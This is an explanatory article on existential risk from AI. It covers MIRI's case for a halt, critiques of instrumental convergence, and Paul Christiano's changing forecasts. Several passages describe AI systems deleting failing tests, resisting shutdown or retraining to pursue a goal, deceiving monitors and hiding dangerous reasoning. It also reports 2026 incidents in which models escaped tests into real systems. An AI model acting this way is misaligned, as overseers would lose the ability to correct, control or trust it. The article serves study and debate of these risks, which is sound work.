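# Existential risk from exponential growth in AI development, and the case for prioritising alignment

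## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. One argument for acting on that risk now starts from the speed at which AI is improving. It ends with advice about alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The argument has five steps:

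1. AI ability is growing fast, perhaps exponentially, and the growth may speed up once AI systems do much of the research that improves them.
2. Systems able to overpower human institutions could therefore arrive soon.
3. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
4. A system of that ability with the wrong goals could cause an irreversible loss of control.
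5. Alignment research lags behind ability, so it should take priority.

Steps 1 and 2 are forecasts, step 3 describes today's engineering, and step 4 is a claim about cause and effect. Only step 5 makes a recommendation, and it does not strictly follow from the others. Someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 might conclude that alignment research needs more money and people, or that nobody should build such systems. The speed of progress affects only how urgent the problem is. Slower progress would delay the danger without removing it, because a powerful system with the wrong goals would be no safer if it arrived later.

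The most pessimistic researchers disagree with the advice to prioritise alignment. Those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, accept a stronger version of steps 1 to 4 than the one above. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field) with anything like current methods. But MIRI doubts that even an urgent, well-funded programme of alignment research would find solutions that work, and wants a worldwide halt to development instead.

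Other researchers think disaster is avoidable but far too likely. They consider alignment work worth doing because they see steps 3 and 4 as serious possibilities rather than near-certainties. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board of the company's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control* relays his warning that the company is not on course to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

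People who deny that there is an emergency reject an earlier step of the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, lists two of their reasons. One is that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, which contradicts step 2. The other is that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, which contradicts step 4.

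Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree* that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their values. They used language models to extract the chains of reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimistic with pessimistic conclusions. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do at present. They disagree about how fast its abilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast are not a random sample of experts, but the finding suggests that evidence could in principle narrow the dispute.

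### How bad a loss of control has to be

Extinction is the simplest existential catastrophe, but it would also be one if people survived and permanently lost any say over their future. AI systems would bring about either outcome through loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. The extreme form of loss of control is AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity.

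Official documents use "loss of control" far more loosely than this. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no agreement on how capable a system would have to be, or on whether people could regain control. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes cases where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which happen every day. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

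Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Step 4 concerns the strict degree, so an incident of deviation supports it only indirectly, by showing that some of the ingredients of strict loss of control exist.

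The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three ingredients for loss of control: the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The propensity could come from a person who deliberately directs a system to escape oversight, but the more common concern is that training produces it by accident. People can also lose control passively, by handing over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow them. The five-step argument mostly concerns active loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers.

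The separate ingredients matter because a misaligned system can still be under control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) states that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, while one that does not might still be held in check by other safeguards. Restrictions and monitoring might therefore prevent step 3 from leading to step 4.

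Uuk and colleagues also graded 19 experimental studies of traits that would make loss of control more likely, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies did well on whether its results would carry over from an artificial test to real use. The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, which the reviewers call a generation behind, so the verdict is a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

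### Misalignment, misuse and misunderstanding

A misaligned system is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend, whether or not anyone has noticed. Misuse is a different problem, in which someone uses a system to cause harm and it works as that user intends.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy for preventing severe harm, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. When a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure, the adversary is the user. When a system gives its overseers answers that it knows are wrong but that survive their scrutiny, the adversary is the system. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so that it includes a bias instilled by training. Vetting customers may keep a dangerous ability away from the hacker, but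 it doesn't help with a system whose own aims are wrong. The two problems can also combine, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to smuggle out a copy of it.

Shah and colleagues treat mistakes separately. An AI system that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. There is no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, should help as much as it does with human error.

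An AI system can fail to do what we asked even when it understands the request, though this is easily mistaken for a lack of ability. Suppose a programmer asks a system to fix some software so that it passes its tests. One system misunderstands and edits the wrong file. Another understands the request but deletes the failing tests, which also produces a clean result. Greater ability should make the misunderstanding rarer, but it would not necessarily make the deletion rarer and could make it harder to spot. Researchers call the deletion reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

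Experiments have produced both halves of this worry on a small scale. In one described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The feedback rewarded a stand-in for the real goal. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. Neither system was dangerous, but the experiments show that a system can be competent while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Step 3 requires only this, though step 4 requires much more.

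Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, attribute much confusion to the word "alignment". The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on keeping very advanced systems from pursuing undesirable ends. People now also use it for the everyday work of getting models to carry out tasks reliably, and for concerns about bias and other social harm. These aims can conflict. For example, training a model to state fewer falsehoods makes it more reliable, but someone who fears takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent without changing its goals. The advice that "alignment should take priority" is therefore ambiguous, and a company could spend heavily on something it calls alignment without addressing the problem in step 3.

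### Why exponential growth leaves little warning

People often say "exponential" when they mean "very fast". Strictly, exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, so that the doubling time stays the same. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it has reached

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Suppose a quantity starts at 1% of some danger threshold and doubles every year. At the end of each of the first six years it stands at 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and it reaches the threshold after log₂ 100 years, or about 6.6. It is at only 10% halfway through that time, and at 50% a year before the end. An official who decided to act once the quantity was halfway to the threshold would have one year left, after more than five in which waiting looked reasonable.

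If the threshold is ten times higher than assumed, the quantity reaches it only 3.3 years later. The doubling time matters more. Reaching the original threshold takes just over 13 years at two years per doubling, and 3.3 years at six months per doubling. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. If each doubling in the example took 20% less time than the one before, the quantity would cross the original threshold in under four years, and the final doubling would take less than four months.

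None of this establishes that AI ability follows the formula. Growth that looks exponential for a while can flatten, and nobody has located the danger threshold on any scale that researchers measure. The surprise also depends on watching the level of ability. Anyone who tracks the doubling time instead sees a steady trend and can project it forward. Such trends exist for AI, the best known being the length of task that AI agents can complete, but a projection gives a date for reaching the threshold only if its location is known.

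Fast growth also differs from a sudden leap. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway acceleration, but for planning purposes they assume that AI ability will rise fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase. On that assumption, developers could still test their safeguards on each new generation of systems before building the next, though they might have very few months to do it.

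### From Good's machine to the 2023 statement

The fear behind step 4 is older than the AI industry. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of a timeline of the subject.

The mathematician I. J. Good described how AI progress could suddenly accelerate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough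 to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

Much of the modern argument is an attempt to take that proviso seriously. Good did not draw the modern conclusion from it, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more probable than not that the machine would appear within the twentieth century, which did not happen (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

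The idea remained marginal for decades. Burden recounts that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge warned of human extinction in 1993, and that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe". From 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the case more formally, asking what goals a superintelligence would have and why it might resist correction. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these questions to a wide audience in 2014. By then neural networks were improving quickly, and researchers could begin to study misaligned behaviour in working systems.

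The argument's public standing changed most sharply in 2023. On 30 May, two months after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls on the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

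After that, nobody could fairly say that only people outside the field were concerned. But the sentence gives little support to the five steps. It contains no probability, date or mention of alignment or loss of control. Someone who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could sign it as readily as someone who feared a misaligned superintelligence, and the two would want quite different responses.

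## The view that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the most pessimistic case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book's thesis, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is narrower than its title. Like MIRI's essay, it covers only systems built with something like current techniques. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares said only that everyone's death was the most likely outcome. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

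They do not think alignment is impossible. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. With it, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He objects that nobody has anything like this textbook and companies are pressing ahead anyway.

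### Training shapes behaviour and leaves the goals open

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas the developers of a modern AI system write a procedure for training a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. The procedure scores the network's output, adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody chooses the final weights, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can edit them by hand to give the system a particular goal. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process to growing an organism rather than engineering a machine.

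The score depends only on what the network does. Suppose developers reward a network whenever human raters find its answers helpful. A network that aims to help people and one that aims to please raters could give the same answers throughout training and get the same high score, even though they would act differently once no rater was watching. MIRI therefore separates "outer alignment", choosing the right goal, from "inner alignment", getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because the choice of goal matters only once developers can reliably instil one.

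MIRI's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but it did not make people value that above all else. It gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, for example, which was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similar proxies, which are aims that match the training target under familiar conditions but differ from it elsewhere. Greater ability would make this worse, because a capable system can create conditions that never arose in training.

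The analogy shows that a simple target need not produce an agent that wants the target, but it is much weaker evidence about how far AI goals will stray. Natural selection had no designer who could notice the taste for sugar and change the selection pressure, whereas AI developers test their systems and retrain them. MIRI replies that retraining mostly changes surface behaviour. A trainer can teach a tiger not to attack without making it care whether the trainer lives. Penalising signs of dangerous thinking could also teach a system to hide them. Scher and colleagues add that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts, which suggests that retraining is imperfect but not that it fails completely.

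### Why almost any goal could bring a system into conflict with people

A wrong goal would matter mainly if the system pursued it persistently. MIRI argues that it probably would, because carrying out a long and complicated task is almost the same thing as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which finds another way to win when an opponent blocks one of its plans, and keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. Stockfish does this without feelings or desires in the human sense. A system that ran a research programme for a year would need the same persistence, since its plans would keep going wrong, and companies want persistent systems because they are useful.

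Stockfish is persistent, but it does not stop anyone from closing the program, because it analyses only chess positions. Persistence becomes dangerous when a system can also reason about its operators.

At that point the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as surviving and gaining resources. Imagine a system that wants only to prove as many theorems as possible. It proves 1,000 a day, and its operators plan to switch it off in 30 days. If it complies, it will prove 30,000. If it prevents the shutdown and runs for a year, it will prove 365,000. Suppose that the operators would switch it off immediately after a failed attempt to resist, so that it proved nothing more. If p is the probability that resistance succeeds, the system does better by resisting when

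p × 365,000 > 30,000

which means when p is above about 8%. If resisting would also let it seize ten times as much computing power, it could prove 3.65 million theorems, and the threshold would fall below 1%.

The same reasoning applies to a system that wants to make paperclips or to cure as many patients as possible. The theorem-proving system also has a reason to resist retraining. If its operators gave it the goal of writing poetry instead, it would stop proving theorems, which is as bad as a shutdown when judged by its current goal.

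MIRI thinks a superintelligence could cause human extinction in several ways, none of which requires malice. People could switch it off or build a rival to it, so it would have a reason to kill them. It could also use the land, water and energy they depend on. Even if it ignored people, its rapidly multiplying machinery could make the planet too hot to live on.

To explain why people would lose such a conflict, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow them down, but expects them to outclass us as a modern army would outclass a medieval one. Some economists argue against this from comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one.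 MIRI answers that this holds only while trade pays better than conquest, and that people stopped keeping most working horses once they had cars. That answer is sound, but it doesn't establish that conquest would succeed. Lawfare's review of the book says Yudkowsky and Soares leave that question open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

### From useful to catastrophic

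The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for instrumental convergence runs together three claims of very different strength:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
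- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad attacks Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a claim that an argument for existential risk needs. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In his view, the argument lacks a reason to think that AI agents would care so little about the harm they did that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

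The theorem-proving example has this gap because it involves a system that cares about nothing except theorems. If the system also minded defying its operators as much as losing 500,000 theorems, it would never resist to gain 365,000. With ten times the computing power on offer, however, it would resist once its chance of success passed about 15%. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", where the agent values its goal so much, at a scale it could feasibly reach, that the goal outweighs the harm to people. The alternative is "catastrophic underweighting", in which the agent gives human disempowerment far too little weight from the start. Either would be dangerous, whereas a system that merely valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but harmless.

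Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors large enough to be dangerous, but researchers have found many small ones. In one experiment, an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys later hoarded keys and ignored the chests. These were very simple systems, though, and Thorstad expects a system with broad knowledge of human affairs to misread its task less often. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

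One reply, in MIRI's essay, is that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. This is a good answer to the cancer example. GPT-4o's response to an imaginary situation shows that it understood the moral objection, but provides little evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. But the reply only makes the test inconclusive, and gives no positive reason to expect catastrophic goals.

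Some researchers have tried to supply that reason mathematically. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, defines an agent's power in a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V* is the total reward from the best plan that starts there. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever goal it turns out to have. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to give an agent more power, and that the best plan tends to keep options open.

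The proof shuffles rewards among states. In a simplified case, an agent that accepts shutdown stays in one state for ever, while an agent that keeps running can settle in any of three others. If we assign four different rewards to these four states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible arrangements, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown in most of them.

Thorstad objects that training does not produce goals by swapping the values assigned to outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's count, most reward functions would now favour entering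 Dreamland. If that is right, developers could easily solve the shutdown problem by adding such states. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to whether an agent would resist shutdown.

These objections show that the theorem does not prove danger, but they weaken MIRI's argument less, because it does not depend on the theorem. The theorem-proving system would avoid Dreamland however large it was, because it would prove no theorems there. The example assumes that training would produce a system with such a narrow goal, and MIRI has a separate argument about training. One commenter on MIRI's essay stated the premise bluntly, saying that current AI systems "probably have alien values", which would leave no place for humans if a system pursued them to the limit.

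Thorstad's point about shuffling does, however, weaken another of MIRI's arguments. MIRI says that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous for us because most goals it could have would lead to very bad outcomes. That would follow if developers picked a goal at random, but they train systems on human writing and reward them for considerate behaviour, so the odds depend on how strongly this training steers the result. MIRI thinks it steers weakly, Thorstad thinks it steers fairly well, and neither has shown how today's methods would work on a superintelligence. Catastrophe therefore remains possible, but Thorstad's criticism removes much of the support for putting its probability above 90%.

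### Why there might be only one try

Engineers usually discover which of their ideas work by watching things fail. MIRI argues that this method fails for superintelligence, and uses the theorem-proving system to show why. If the system has a 1% chance of defeating its operators and could gain only the extra year, it does better by complying, but if its chance rises to 20%, it does better by resisting. Its goal has not changed, so the operators would have learned very little from years of good behaviour while it was weak. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* puts the limit of learning from failure at the point where "failure kills the observer".

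Some people reply that AI will improve gradually and give plenty of warning. In the discussion of MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky answered with a story about raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can learn a lot while the dragon is too young to burn the city, but they must eventually rely on those lessons to handle one that can. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred with different owners. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes a similar comparison with space probes. Engineers can send a probe new software after launch, but they can't repair it in person. If a fault stops the probe from receiving messages, they can't fix it remotely either, just as people can't use an off switch that an AI system has already disabled.

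In remarks quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and he accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the two claims.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed the objection in his exchange with Yudkowsky under MIRI's essay. A system becomes dangerous when it both wants to take over and is able to, and Shlegeris sees no strong reason to expect the motive and the ability to arrive together. If systems start plotting long before they could win, researchers can catch them and test remedies. If systems far surpass people before they start plotting, people can use them to work on alignment. Shlegeris still puts the chance of AI takeover at about 35%, but he says Yudkowsky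 showed only some risk in the step from safe tests to real danger, yet treated failure as probable.

Yudkowsky responded by imagining two dozen things changing between the safe period and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. If those surprises cause a third of the researchers' solutions to fail, everyone dies. Another participant pointed out that this assumes every solution has to work. If several monitors watch a system and any one of them can trigger a shutdown, it is enough for two thirds of them to work. This holds if the monitors fail independently, but a system clever enough to deceive one monitor might deceive them all in the same way. Yudkowsky invented the numbers for illustration, so the example explains his pessimism but is not evidence for it.

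The argument also makes the theory hard to test. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could win, good behaviour does not count against the theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against the book in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The charge is only partly fair, because many people, including Yudkowsky, predicted reward hacking years before it became a practical problem, as Shlegeris noted in the discussion under MIRI's essay. But many less pessimistic researchers predicted it too, so its appearance is no more evidence for extinction than for a problem that developers can manage.

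### Why slower progress would not be enough

Fast progress makes the single try harder because it leaves less time to prepare. Scher and colleagues report that some independent experts' median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They warn that AI systems might then produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition between the United States and China to build such systems first would encourage both to cut corners on safety.

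Yet MIRI's argument does not depend on a sudden acceleration. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against a critical reviewer, notes that the book's fictional takeover deliberately features AI systems that cannot improve themselves much. Slower progress would give researchers more years to study weaker systems, but they would still have to rely on what they had learned when they first faced one that could take over. MIRI thinks the extra years would help only if people used them to understand how training produces goals. Shlegeris and other critics expect gradual progress to help much more.

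MIRI asks for a halt rather than simply more money for alignment because it thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. It also distrusts a crash programme because few people could tell good solutions from bad ones, and officials would struggle to identify them among the many who have reasons to oversell their own ideas. With most technologies, a failed prototype would show that a solution was bad, but with superintelligence the decisive failure would come too late to correct.

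A halt would not fully remove this difficulty. MIRI wants it to last at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves, but that consensus could be wrong, because scientists would still have to judge a method that nobody had tried on a system able to take over. But they would have decades to develop a theory and look for its flaws, and less commercial pressure to declare it ready.

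The case for stopping also requires much less confidence than MIRI has, so someone who accepts every criticism of the 90% figure could still accept it. Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's governance team and propose an international agreement to enforce a halt, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They point out that governments strictly control nuclear power to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

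## Researchers who think disaster avoidable and still call the risk too high

Many researchers reject MIRI's near-certainty and still put the chance of catastrophe at around one in ten or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) collected some well-known estimates, which already varied widely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2% and the philosopher William MacAskill 3%. Paul Christiano gave 10–20%, people working on alignment averaged about 30%, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave 50% on a somewhat related question. Yudkowsky appeared to be above 90%.

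Most people in the middle of this range accept that training can give an AI system the wrong goals, and that a powerful enough system with the wrong goals could take over. They disagree with MIRI about how likely people are to notice the problem and fix it before that happens.

### Why they are less pessimistic than MIRI

For years Christiano offered the main alternative to Yudkowsky's views among people who worried about AI early. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, who had followed the subject since about 2010, remembers the two as its leading thinkers. Yudkowsky thought alignment needed new theoretical foundations, while Christiano saw a reasonable chance of aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning.

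Part of their disagreement was about the shape of progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that AIs that were mediocre at research should come before excellent ones, and would already be worth a lot of money. With many companies looking for every improvement, huge unexpected leaps should be rare. Even this "gradual" four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

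Gradual progress also makes it more likely that people will get the early warnings Shlegeris described, from systems still too weak to win, which would give governments a reason to act. The summer of 2026 provided something like a test of this. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The warning came before any catastrophe and the companies responded to it, but pausing some tests is a much smaller step than pausing the development of stronger models.

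The middle group also expects alignment methods to improve with practice. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the system is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers have used it on successive generations of models, found ways it fails, and changed it. MIRI expects the lessons to stop applying when they matter most, while Christiano and others expect at least some of them to carry over, particularly if AI systems help people check work too difficult for them to judge alone.

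Karnofsky's *Success without dignity*, which draws heavily on conversations with Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman, describes how this might be enough. It divides the task into stopping misaligned systems of roughly human ability and then keeping stronger systems aligned. People who managed the first, easier part would have a very large workforce of aligned AI systems to help with the second. Karnofsky argues that the world would by then be so different that almost any outcome should count as possible. This is not yet a plan, and it would fail if the early systems only appeared to be aligned.

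Others are less sure than MIRI that the problem is hard. One participant in the discussion under *Concrete reasons for hope about AI* differed from Nate Soares in thinking that there is not enough evidence to predict confidently how difficult future problems will be, and that careful companies could avoid actively causing a catastrophe. Christiano said much the same in 2023, and he was equally unsympathetic to anyone confident that the problem would be easy.

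Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even likely, from first principles. In his view, the usual argument from instrumental convergence assumes that a system pursues one goal coldly and consistently, whereas real models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text. This makes them less like MIRI's theorem-prover but creates other dangers. A model might, for instance, copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else.

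Amodei also describes a small success for trial and error. In one experiment, a version of Anthropic's model Claude learned to cheat on its training tasks after its trainers had told it not to, and then behaved badly in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad character. When the trainers told it that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the wider bad behaviour stopped. Nobody would have found this odd fix by theory alone, which supports the case for learning by practice, but it also shows how little anyone can predict the effects of training. Amodei also has an obvious interest in concluding that a careful company can keep building more powerful systems.

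### Why the danger still looks serious to them

Christiano's old argument for optimism relied on gradual progress, which helps only if people have time to learn something between one generation of AI systems and the next. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says the risk has become acute mainly because automated AI research might remove that time. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and Christiano's own estimate ranges from several months to several years. He thinks the feedback from better AI to faster research might then be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If it is, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

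His other reason is that companies now train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for results, and the agent learns to get as much reward as it can. It may end up with a proxy goal of the kind MIRI describes, which would give it a motive to undermine human control and hide what it has done. Christiano believes the incidents of 2026 show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, after which "most people could die".

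This last prediction is close to MIRI's. Christiano and MIRI disagree mostly about whether its condition will be met, since Christiano thinks developers could make a large difference by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence about risk and agreeing on common standards. His view is more hopeful about institutions, and events can easily count against it.

### How Christiano's forecast has changed

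In 2023 Christiano published a set of estimates that people often quote without saying which question he was answering. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points from systems that people build and 7 from even smarter systems that those systems build later.

He put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20%. Takeover accounted for 11 points and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in those ten years. That figure adds the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

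A journalist could therefore accurately report Christiano's estimate as 11%, 22% or 46%. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023), he gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die, and perhaps up to a 50-50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. These roughly match his 11% and 46% figures. He warned readers not to take the precision seriously, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

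The 2023 figures had no calendar dates because they all started from the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026 he gave dated estimates in his statement on joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, putting the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expected the yearly risk to rise.

According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano has long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. The statement attributed the greater alarm to the recent trajectory of AI ability and the continued difficulty of alignment.

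Two months later he was more worried still. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did.

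Most of the press coverage focused on a more personal remark. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The remark could be true even if most of the audience would probably die of something else, because an AI accident would only have to be likelier than any other single cause, such as heart disease or cancer.

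In an interview published on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nothing slowed development. Patel's summary adds that such a system would be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

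The one-in-three figure is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, though people have sometimes repeated it as the chance of a takeover. Suppose a takeover within the year requires superintelligence. If, at full speed, the chance of superintelligence is about 33% and the chance of takeover is well above 10%, then Christiano must think a superintelligence built that quickly would have more than a 30% chance of taking over within the year.

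| Date | Event | Assumption | Estimate |
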